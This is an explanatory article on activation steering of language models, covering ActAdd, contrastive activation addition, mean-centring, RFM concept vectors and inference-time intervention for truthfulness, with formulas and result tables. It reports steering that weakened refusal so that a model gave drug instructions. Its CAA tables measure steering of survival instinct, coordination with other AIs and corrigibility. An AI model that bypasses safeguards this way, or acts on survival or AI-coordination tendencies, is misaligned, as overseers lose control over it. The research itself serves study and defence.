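# Activation steering: controlling neural networks by changing their activations at inference

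## What it means to add a vector to a model's activations

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a trained neural network's behavior by altering its internal activations while it runs. In the most common form, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the network has computed at an intermediate stage, and the computation continues from there. The network's weights, the parameters set by training, don't change. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the opening "I hate you because" and added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate"; the model completed the sentence with a declaration of love. Researchers first made such interventions to study how models work inside, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Weights to Activations*,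 and later used them to control tone, topic, truthfulness or the refusal of harmful requests.

### How a language model computes the next word

Most work on steering concerns large language models, which are usually transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the model's layers (GPT-3, from OpenAI, has 96) takes the current stream as input and adds its output back, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This matters for steering because whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*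 (2021). The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position.

A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, such as from a name early in a sentence to a pronoun that refers to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then does nonlinear computation on each position separately. Before each part, layer normalisation brings the residual stream vector to a standard scale, so how much an added vector matters depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to.

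After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each score, or logit, is the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

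Much of the steering literature describes activations geometrically. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths; it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and high values often signal broken text. If the model gives each token in the text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

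### The formula, and why it amounts to a bias

Additive steering is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Steering changes the activation h at one layer, called the injection layer, to h′ = h + αv, and the later layers receive h′ instead of h. The steering vector v has as many entries as h. The strength α is a single number that multiplies v, and a negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Researchers often obtain v by taking the difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts, and they usually choose α by trial and error.

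The formula doesn't specify the layers or token positions at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at a subset of token positions in one layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes adding the same vector at every position in every layer except the first two and the last two.

Many components of a neural network already multiply an input x by a weight matrix W and then add a bias b, a constant that does not depend on the input. Adding a steering vector to the output gives Wx + b + αv, which equals Wx + (b + αv), so the steered component behaves exactly like an unsteered one with a different bias. This is why Turner and colleagues use the term "virtual bias terms". In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shift the outputs of selected attention heads. These shifts add up to one constant vector per layer,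 so they wrote that constant into the bias terms of a LLaMA-2 model (one of Meta's openly released language models) and published the result as a stand-alone model.

The equivalence with a bias fails when the vector is added at only some positions or when its strength varies with the input, because a bias is the same at every position and for every input. Tuning an existing bias is also not always equivalent to training a steering vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares the two for a bias inside a layer, whose effect must pass through the layer's nonlinear function before it reaches the residual stream. A steering vector acts on the stream directly and can move it in any direction.

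To add a vector, a program must access the model's activations in the middle of a computation and overwrite them. This requires having the weights on one's own hardware or using a host that offers such access. Turner and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces generally did not provide this access.

### A model with two numbers

A toy model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "good" and "bad". The first number is the logit of "good" and the second is the logit of "bad". For one prompt, the final activation is (1, 2), so the probability of "good" is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 0.27. Adding v = (1, −1) raises the first number and lowers the second. The table gives the probability of "good" for this prompt and for two others, one leaning heavily towards "bad" and the other heavily towards "good".

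| Strength α | Prompt with h = (1, 2) | Prompt with h = (1, 4) | Prompt with h = (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The log-odds of "good" against "bad" are the difference between the logits, h₁ − h₂ + 2α, so each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the prompt. The same increase in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 adds 0.46 to the probability of "good" in the first column, 0.22 in the second and 0.04 in the third, where it was already close to 1.

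At α = 5 the prompt has little effect on the output. Without steering, the three prompts gave probabilities of "good" from 0.05 to 0.95, and now they all give practically the same one. The vector 5v has a length of about 7.1, against 2.2 for the original activation (1, 2), so their sum, (6, −3), points in nearly the same direction as v (cosine 0.95). A real model would normalise the activation before computing logits. If the toy model did so too, dividing the activation by its root mean square, the probability of "good" at α = 5 would be 0.87 and no steering strength could raise it above 0.88, but the prompt's influence would shrink in the same way.

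The same arithmetic applies to a full vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the probability of a token as proportional to the exponential of the dot product between a context vector and the token's vector. If u_a and u_b are the vectors of tokens a and b, then adding αv to the context vector changes the log-odds of a against b by αv·(u_a − u_b), again independently of the prompt. This formula is exact only when the vector is added at the end of the network. A vector added at a middle layer then passes through attention heads, MLPs and normalisation, and no such simple formula describes its effect on the output.

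### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

Steering is one of several ways to change a finished model's behaviour, and they differ in what they alter and when.

| Method | What changes | When | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | At each use | Leave the extra text out |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Before use | Restore the old weights |
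| Weight editing | Selected weights, through a targeted change | Before use | Restore the old weights |
| Activation steering | The activations | During each run | Stop adding the vector |

The last two rows can overlap. Li and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 by putting the constant in a bias term, which makes the same intervention a weight edit.

A prompt also changes a model's activations, but only through the model's ordinary computation, so the activations it produces are always ones that some text produces. An added vector isn't limited in this way. Turner and colleagues speculate about a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet no prompt may bring out eloquent mathematics, because nothing in the training data combined them. Activating both at once by steering might. Turner and colleagues doubt that steering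 could teach a model a new skill, and consider fine-tuning more flexible for that purpose. A simpler advantage of steering is that its strength can be adjusted continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding numbers to a loosely chosen place in memory would make most computer programs produce garbage. The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation of why a transformer can still work after a vector is added to its activations. As Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic stated it in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as sentiment, the language of a text or the gender of a noun. The idea comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though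 one fixed vector separated male from female.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, the accuracy of linear probes on the activations depended heavily on the choice of feature. Probes for black against white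 pieces reached 62–75%, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

The survey sets out a three-part statement by Kiho Park and colleagues that is the most useful one for steering. For pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, it holds that the differences lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Measuring a concept is separate from changing it. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation, which means that a probe can find the feature in the activations, from using it, which means that the model's later computation depends on it. Park and colleagues unify the three parts mathematically, but only for the last layer. In experiments, the linear structure is usually clearest, and interventions are usually most effective, in the middle of the network. The survey lists this mismatch as an open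 problem.

### The argument for steering, in five premises

The hypothesis alone is not enough to make a steering vector work. Suppose a developer computes a vector from examples of a behaviour and expects that adding it will increase that behaviour on any prompt and change nothing else. That expectation depends on five premises.

1. The behaviour corresponds to a direction. At the injection layer there must be a direction along which activations differ according to how far the model shows the behaviour. This is the linear representation hypothesis applied to a single case, and often to something more complicated than the gender of a noun, such as honesty or a willingness to refuse.

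2. The data recover that direction and not a correlate. Truthful example answers may also be more cautious than false ones, and a vector computed from them could then point towards caution. Li and colleagues raised this doubt about an earlier method for finding directions of truth, saying that it was unclear whether its directions were causal or merely correlated with the model's processing of truth. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, likewise warns that probes often find features with no causal relevance.

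3. Later layers respond to the added direction as they would to a naturally occurring one. In ordinary operation an activation moves along a direction because something in the text moved it, and much else in the stream moves at the same time. A steering vector changes the one without the other. Turner and colleagues were surprised that activations from separate runs could combine at all, given that nobody had trained the model for it.

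4. The effect is similar on every input. Turner and colleagues state this as part of their hypothesis: the direction for love and hate, say, stays about the same across a broad class of inputs. In the two-word model it holds exactly for the log-odds, though not for the probabilities.

5. Other behaviour is left alone. Park and colleagues build this into their definition, where the intervention changes the target concept and leaves unchanged any concept that can vary independently of it. Crowding could make that difficult. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises, networks fit many features into a limited number of dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular but not quite, and accept some interference in return. If the two-word model had a third word, "loud", whose logit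 was half the first number, then adding v would raise that logit too, although nobody had asked for it. Any such unintended change is an off-target effect.

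## Steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts

By 2016, researchers working on image generators had found directions in activation space that added a smile to a face. An early counterpart for text was the Plug and Play Language Model, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020. It needs a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment. As the language model writes, the method computes the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest, and shifts the activations that way. It recomputes the shift at each step, so it doesn't produce a vector that can be stored and reused.

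In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues found vectors that make an unmodified model write a given sentence. They searched for each vector separately using gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers in small steps. According to Turner and colleagues, the output matched the target sentence almost perfectly on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and the vectors could also transfer style from one text to another.

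### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction. Their method, Activation Addition or ActAdd, has six steps.

1. Write two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces at the end until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt up to the injection layer and record the activation at every token position.
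4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the result by the strength.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled differences to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the computation continue.

Step 4 produces one vector per token position, so a pair of three-token prompts changes three positions of the user's prompt. The other positions are affected only through attention heads that read from the altered ones. The method needs no gradients, so any machine that can run the model can also compute the vector.

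The best-documented example is a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The contrasting prompt was blank. Turner and colleagues injected the vector at each layer in turn and counted the completions that contained wedding-related words. About 2% of completions contained such words without steering, compared with more than 90% when the vector was injected at the best layer. The effect was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined. The test is lenient because a completion can contain wedding-related words and still be poor text.

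Adding the vector had a different effect from putting the word "weddings" in the prompt. In a test on sentences from web pages, the vector lowered perplexity to 0.875 of its usual value on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, on other sentences. Putting the word in front of each sentence lowered perplexity to 0.890 on sentences about weddings but raised it to 1.132 on the others, which means the word made the model worse at predicting unrelated text.

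In another test, they took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" from the embeddings, before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20. This made the completions barely angrier, if at all, whereas the difference taken at layer 20 had a strong effect. Much of that effect therefore seems to depend on processing by the model's layers. The embedding difference's smaller size may explain part of the gap, since activations are much smaller at the start of the network.

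Turner and colleagues measured the love-hate vector's effect on toxicity using 1,000 prompts from a benchmark of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. They tested OPT, an older open model from Meta, and LLaMA-3. In the table, disfluency is the continuation's perplexity according to a GPT-3 model, and relevance is the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the continuation.

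| Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| OPT, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering reduced OPT's toxicity by 16% but raised its disfluency by 55%. It reduced LLaMA-3's toxicity by 5% and its fluency only slightly. The prompted version of OPT was more toxic than the unmodified model, so it is a weak baseline. Steering changed sentiment more than toxicity. When LLaMA-3 continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 0.417 to 0.669, but also raised disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2.

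The paper also lists failures. "Love" minus a blank prompt did not work, although "Love" minus "Hate" did. A wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences. A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. Subtracting "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" made the model place the tower in Rome, but the model went on to describe the Vatican and the dome of St Peter's, so the vector may have represented Rome in general more than the one changed fact. Turner and colleagues say that they tried various pairs until some worked and printed the best of three completions, so their examples show that a single pair can be enough, but not that it usually is.

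### Contrastive Activation Addition

Two prompts differ in more than the property that their author had in mind. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Their method, CAA, uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the last step, where one ends with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the opposite letter. The vector is the mean difference between the activations at that letter:

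v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(qᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(qᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of questions, qᵢ is the i-th question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are its two answer letters, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. During generation, CAA adds this vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while ActAdd changes only the first few positions.

Averaging helps because each pair's difference contains both the effect of the behaviour and an error specific to that question. If the errors are independent and average to zero, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of pairs, so the error with 400 pairs is a twentieth of the error with one.

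Averaging does not reduce errors that always point the same way. Suppose an activation consisted of three numbers, for corrigibility, the answer letter (1 for A, −1 for B) and politeness. In one question the corrigible answer is A and the difference is (0.8, 2, 0.5). In another it is B and the difference is (1.2, −2, 0.5). The mean is (1, 0, 0.5). The letter cancels, but politeness remains because the corrigible answer was more polite both times. More questions of the same kind would not remove it. The letter would also remain if the corrigible answer were always A. Averaging therefore supports the second premise, that the data recover the behaviour and not a correlate, only to the extent that the questions vary everything else.

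Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2, which had already been trained on human feedback. Before steering, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations along the two directions in which they vary most. The activations always separated by answer letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. The change was abrupt in the model with 7 billion parameters, where the activations for refusal were not clearly separated at layer 9 but were visibly separated at layer 10. A dataset whose activations never separate by behaviour is unlikely to give a useful vector, so the plot is an easy way to check the first premise.

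For the layer sweep, they added each vector at one layer at a time, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 questions not used to compute the vector. The effect peaked at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, at similar depths for all the behaviours. They used the same strengths at every layer and note that the best layer might differ if each layer had its own strength. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information that the vector changes.

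The next table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asks for the behaviour. Each score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Prompt only | Prompt and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
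| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Corrigibility rose from 0.57 to 0.83, slightly more than the prompt achieved. The vector alone beat the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and adding the vector to the prompt raised the score further for five. Panickssery and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good prompts, so a better one might narrow the gap.

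Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to make the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear, but it lowered sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. A change of 0.03 on 50 questions could be chance, but sycophancy didn't increase as intended with the system prompt either. Even when the average moves as intended, a vector can push behaviour in the opposite direction on some inputs, which are called anti-steerable.

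Results on open-ended questions do not always match those on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26, but the refusal vector at strength 1 left the refusal rating unchanged at 4.62.

To compare steering with fine-tuning on the same open-ended questions, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice answers they had used to compute the vectors. The corrigibility rating was 2.82 in the original model, 4.70 with steering, 6.49 after fine-tuning and 7.28 with both. Fine-tuning alone scored higher than steering alone for five of the seven behaviours, even though the researchers had not tried to optimise its settings. For sycophancy, however, the rating fell to zero after fine-tuning, although the model had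 been trained to give sycophantic answers. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while computing a vector took less than five minutes on one. These results support using CAA more because it needs little compute and adds to the effect of other methods than because it outperforms them.

To check whether steering harms general ability, Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with each question cut to two answer options. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They call the effect insignificant, but guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which gave the lowest result, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

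### Behaviours without an opposite

CAA requires an opposite for every example, but some targets, such as fantasy stories, have no clear opposite. The simplest alternative is to use the average activation over many fantasy stories as the vector, but this works badly. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) explains why in a short derivation.

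Language-model activations do not scatter evenly around zero. They sit around a point some distance away from it, so each activation x in the target dataset is roughly

x = αf + b + e

where f is the direction of the target behaviour, α is how strongly it is present, b is the offset common to all the model's activations, and e is whatever is special to that piece of text. Over many texts e averages out and the mean approaches αf + b. Because b is large and has nothing to do with fantasy, most of the vector is wasted. Mean-centring estimates b by averaging activations over a sample of general training text, and subtracts it.

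Centring changes which tokens a vector most resembles. In GPT-2-XL, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all most resembled the same five tokens, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy vector was closest to tokens such as "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science-fiction vector to tokens such as "humankind" and "interstellar". Jorgensen and colleagues also tested vectors meant to trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and centring did not help at every layer.

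Taking the difference of two means removes the offset b, because b is part of both. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why ActAdd's subtraction works. Their experiments on toxic comments also show how much the choice of examples matters. A vector computed from affectionate text reduced toxicity the most but also made the output more positive, while a vector from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the output much more positive.

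### Which text, and which token

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the slow work of writing contrast pairs for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the pipeline starts from a plain-language description of the trait and computes the vector as the difference in means between two groups of activations. Developers can subtract the vector from the activations of a model that has picked up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, or use it to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Later work used the same pipeline to compute a vector for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined the ten vectors by arithmetic. As with handwritten pairs, any other difference between the two groups of examples also goes into the vector.

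Each of these recipes can be applied to different activations. CAA reads one token, the answer letter, while other methods average over a whole response. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the source of the activations. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of target behaviour: mentioning something such as cats or coffee, writing in a certain style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. For an emoji-heavy style, the source text could be an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same text plus an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. They counted a steered output as a success only if a judging model found that it was readable and showed the target behaviour.

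| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source contains no examples of the behaviour, and the sources made up entirely of the behaviour do worst. Ye and colleagues explain this by what the model is doing at each token. At the end of an unanswered question, the model is about to produce emojis, and the activation there reflects that preparation. After the answer, the activation reflects what the text already contains, which a probe may read easily even if it doesn't make the model use emojis again.

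This is hard to test with styles, because a model halfway through an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emojis. The experiments therefore used tasks that a single word completes, such as giving the opposite of "big". Activations read just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over text that included it. A further test used vectors from sources with an instruction, a question and an answer. Removing their component along the "about to answer" direction reduced success from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma-2 and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5.

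CAA may fit this account even though it reads the activation after the answer letter has appeared. Panickssery and colleagues found that a model that has just given a letter usually goes on to justify it, so the behaviour is still about to happen at that point. This may be why the position works.

The explanation also led to a better method. An activation at the end of an unfinished answer reflects the target, but also the question, the chat format and the first words of the answer. To remove these other influences, Ye and colleagues run the model again on only the closing question and unfinished answer, without the instruction and examples that call for the target, and subtract that activation. This method, which they call tail subtraction, resembles mean-centring but gives each example its own matched baseline. Compared with an ordinary mean difference, it raised the success rate from 0.601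 to 0.863 in Gemma-2, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen2.5.

These are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, so a user who must choose one setting in advance should expect lower scores. The advantage of reading activations before the answer remained when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. They reach a different conclusion about which source text to use from Chen and colleagues, who had compared sources for only a few personality traits. The disagreement may come partly from the target behaviours, because showing a behaviour and continuing it are hardest to separate for traits and styles.

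### Vectors from trained classifiers

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses five methods to turn two sets of activations into a direction: the difference in means, PCA, linear regression, logistic regression and Recursive Feature Machines. The two regression methods train a probe to separate the sets and use its weights as the vector. The difference in means includes every difference between the averages, while linear regression gives less weight to directions in which activations also vary widely within each set.

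Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) replace the linear probe with a nonlinear one. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied them to language models. They start with prompts labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not; the prompts need not come in pairs. A predictor f then estimates the label of an activation from the labels of similar activations, where the similarity of x and z is

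K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

The number L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at the start all directions count equally. After fitting f, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇f at every training example. It then replaces M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, which is large along directions in which the prediction changes quickly. It fits f again with the new M, so differences along those directions count more, and repeats the procedure several times.

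The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the direction that means "more" of the concept must be chosen separately. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) picks the sign for which an activation's position along the vector correlates positively with its label. Only the method for finding the vector is nonlinear. Beaglehole and colleagues then steer by adding one vector per layer at every token position.

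It is less clear how much the added complexity of RFMs helps. Beaglehole and colleagues tested how well different methods detect hallucinations from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At the best single layer, RFMs reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for linear regression and 92.8% for logistic regression. With all layers combined, RFMs reached 93.8% and linear regression 92.9%. The gap was wider when they applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, where a single-layer RFM reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. For steering, which these figures don't measure, they report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some concepts that RFM vectors could control, and that adding several RFM vectors together produced combinations such as dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

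The work appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's press release *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the researchers steered open models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. They needed fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics processor to compute a vector. Steering improved the translation of Python code into C++. Weakening the concept of refusal made a model give instructions for using cocaine. The researchers observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but they could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

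## Shifting selected attention heads toward truthful answers

A language model can give a false answer even when a probe on its activations can distinguish that answer from a true one. Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to make the model's answers reflect the information that probes detect. ITI shifts the outputs of a few dozen attention heads while the model generates text.

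### Questions that invite false answers

The main test of ITI is *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. That left 437, and they wrote another 380 without testing them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 said that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

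The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at reproducing their training text, including its popular errors. That text may contain both a myth and its refutation, so a false answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the correct information.

### Probe accuracy and answer accuracy

TruthfulQA provides several true and false reference answers for each question. Li and colleagues turned them into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and ran LLaMA-7B on every pair. They recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token and trained one logistic-regression probe per head on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, many probes did little better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Only 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's own written answers were true. Li and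 colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and answer accuracy but don't show the calculation; these two figures differ by about 52 points.

The size of the gap means little because the tasks differ. A probe only has to classify an answer that someone else has written, and random guessing would be right half the time. Guessing gives no comparable baseline for writing a true answer, and many of the questions were in the benchmark because a language model had failed them.

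*Inside-Out* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by testing a probe and the model's outputs on the same task, ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The output-based rankings use measures such as the model's verdict when asked whether an answer is true. The probe did better in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact, by an average of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. This shows that models hold some factual information that doesn't appear in their outputs, though the amount varies greatly between models.

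### How ITI shifts the heads

ITI ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keeps the best K. At every token the model generates, it changes the attention part of each layer to

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is the residual stream before the attention heads write to it and x′ is the stream afterward. The output of head h is aₕ, and the matrix Qₕ converts it into an update to the stream. The direction θₕ has length 1 and points from false toward true answers. The number σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the steering strength. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero.

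The formula includes the standard deviation σₕ because activations vary more in some heads than in others. Suppose one head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction and another's have a standard deviation of 3. Adding 2 to both would shift the first by ten standard deviations and the second by less than one. Multiplying by σₕ lets the same α work for all the heads. With α = 2, the first moves by 0.4 and the second by 6, which is two standard deviations in each case.

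The published *honest llama 7B*, a version of the model with the shift built into its weights, shifts 48 heads (K = 48), fewer than 5% of the total, by 15 standard deviations each (α = 15). This takes each head far outside the range that ordinary text produces along its direction, which gives considerable reason to doubt the third premise, that later layers respond to an added direction as they would to a natural one. The effect on the residual stream is milder than one might expect from a shift of that size, because the other heads and the MLPs still write to it as usual.

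Li and colleagues compared three ways to choose θₕ, with a random direction as a control. The first uses the probe's weights. The second uses the difference between the mean activations on true and false answers. The third, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is an earlier method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite receive probabilities that add up to one. Li and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each direction. In the table, the second column of scores is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The KL divergence measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, with 0 meaning no change.

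| Direction | True (%) | True × informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.6 | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 32.3 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 34.7 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 36.3 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 45.1 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference raised truthfulness by 13.5 points, while steering along the probe weights raised it by less than five, even though the probe was trained to separate true from false. This can happen when the numbers in a head's output are correlated. For example, a head might output two numbers, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, with true answers exceeding false ones on average by 1 on the first number and 0.5 on the second. The best linear classifier then weights the two numbers in the ratio 2.9 to −2.1, subtracting the second to cancel noise that the two share. Steering along those weights would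 lower the second number, even though it is higher in true answers, while steering along the mean difference would raise both.

The mean difference also disturbed the model more than the other directions did, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger intervention. Truth may involve more than one direction. A second probe, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance, and Li and colleagues conclude that truth occupies a subspace.

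### What ITI gained and what it cost

The next table adds Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made by training LLaMA further. Alpaca was trained on examples of instructions and responses, and Vicuna on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether written answers were true and informative. Multiple choice is the share of questions on which the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any false one. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, measured on ordinary web text. The few-shot prompt contains sample questions from the benchmark with true answers.

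| Model | True (%) | True × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca, ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 2.63 | 0 |
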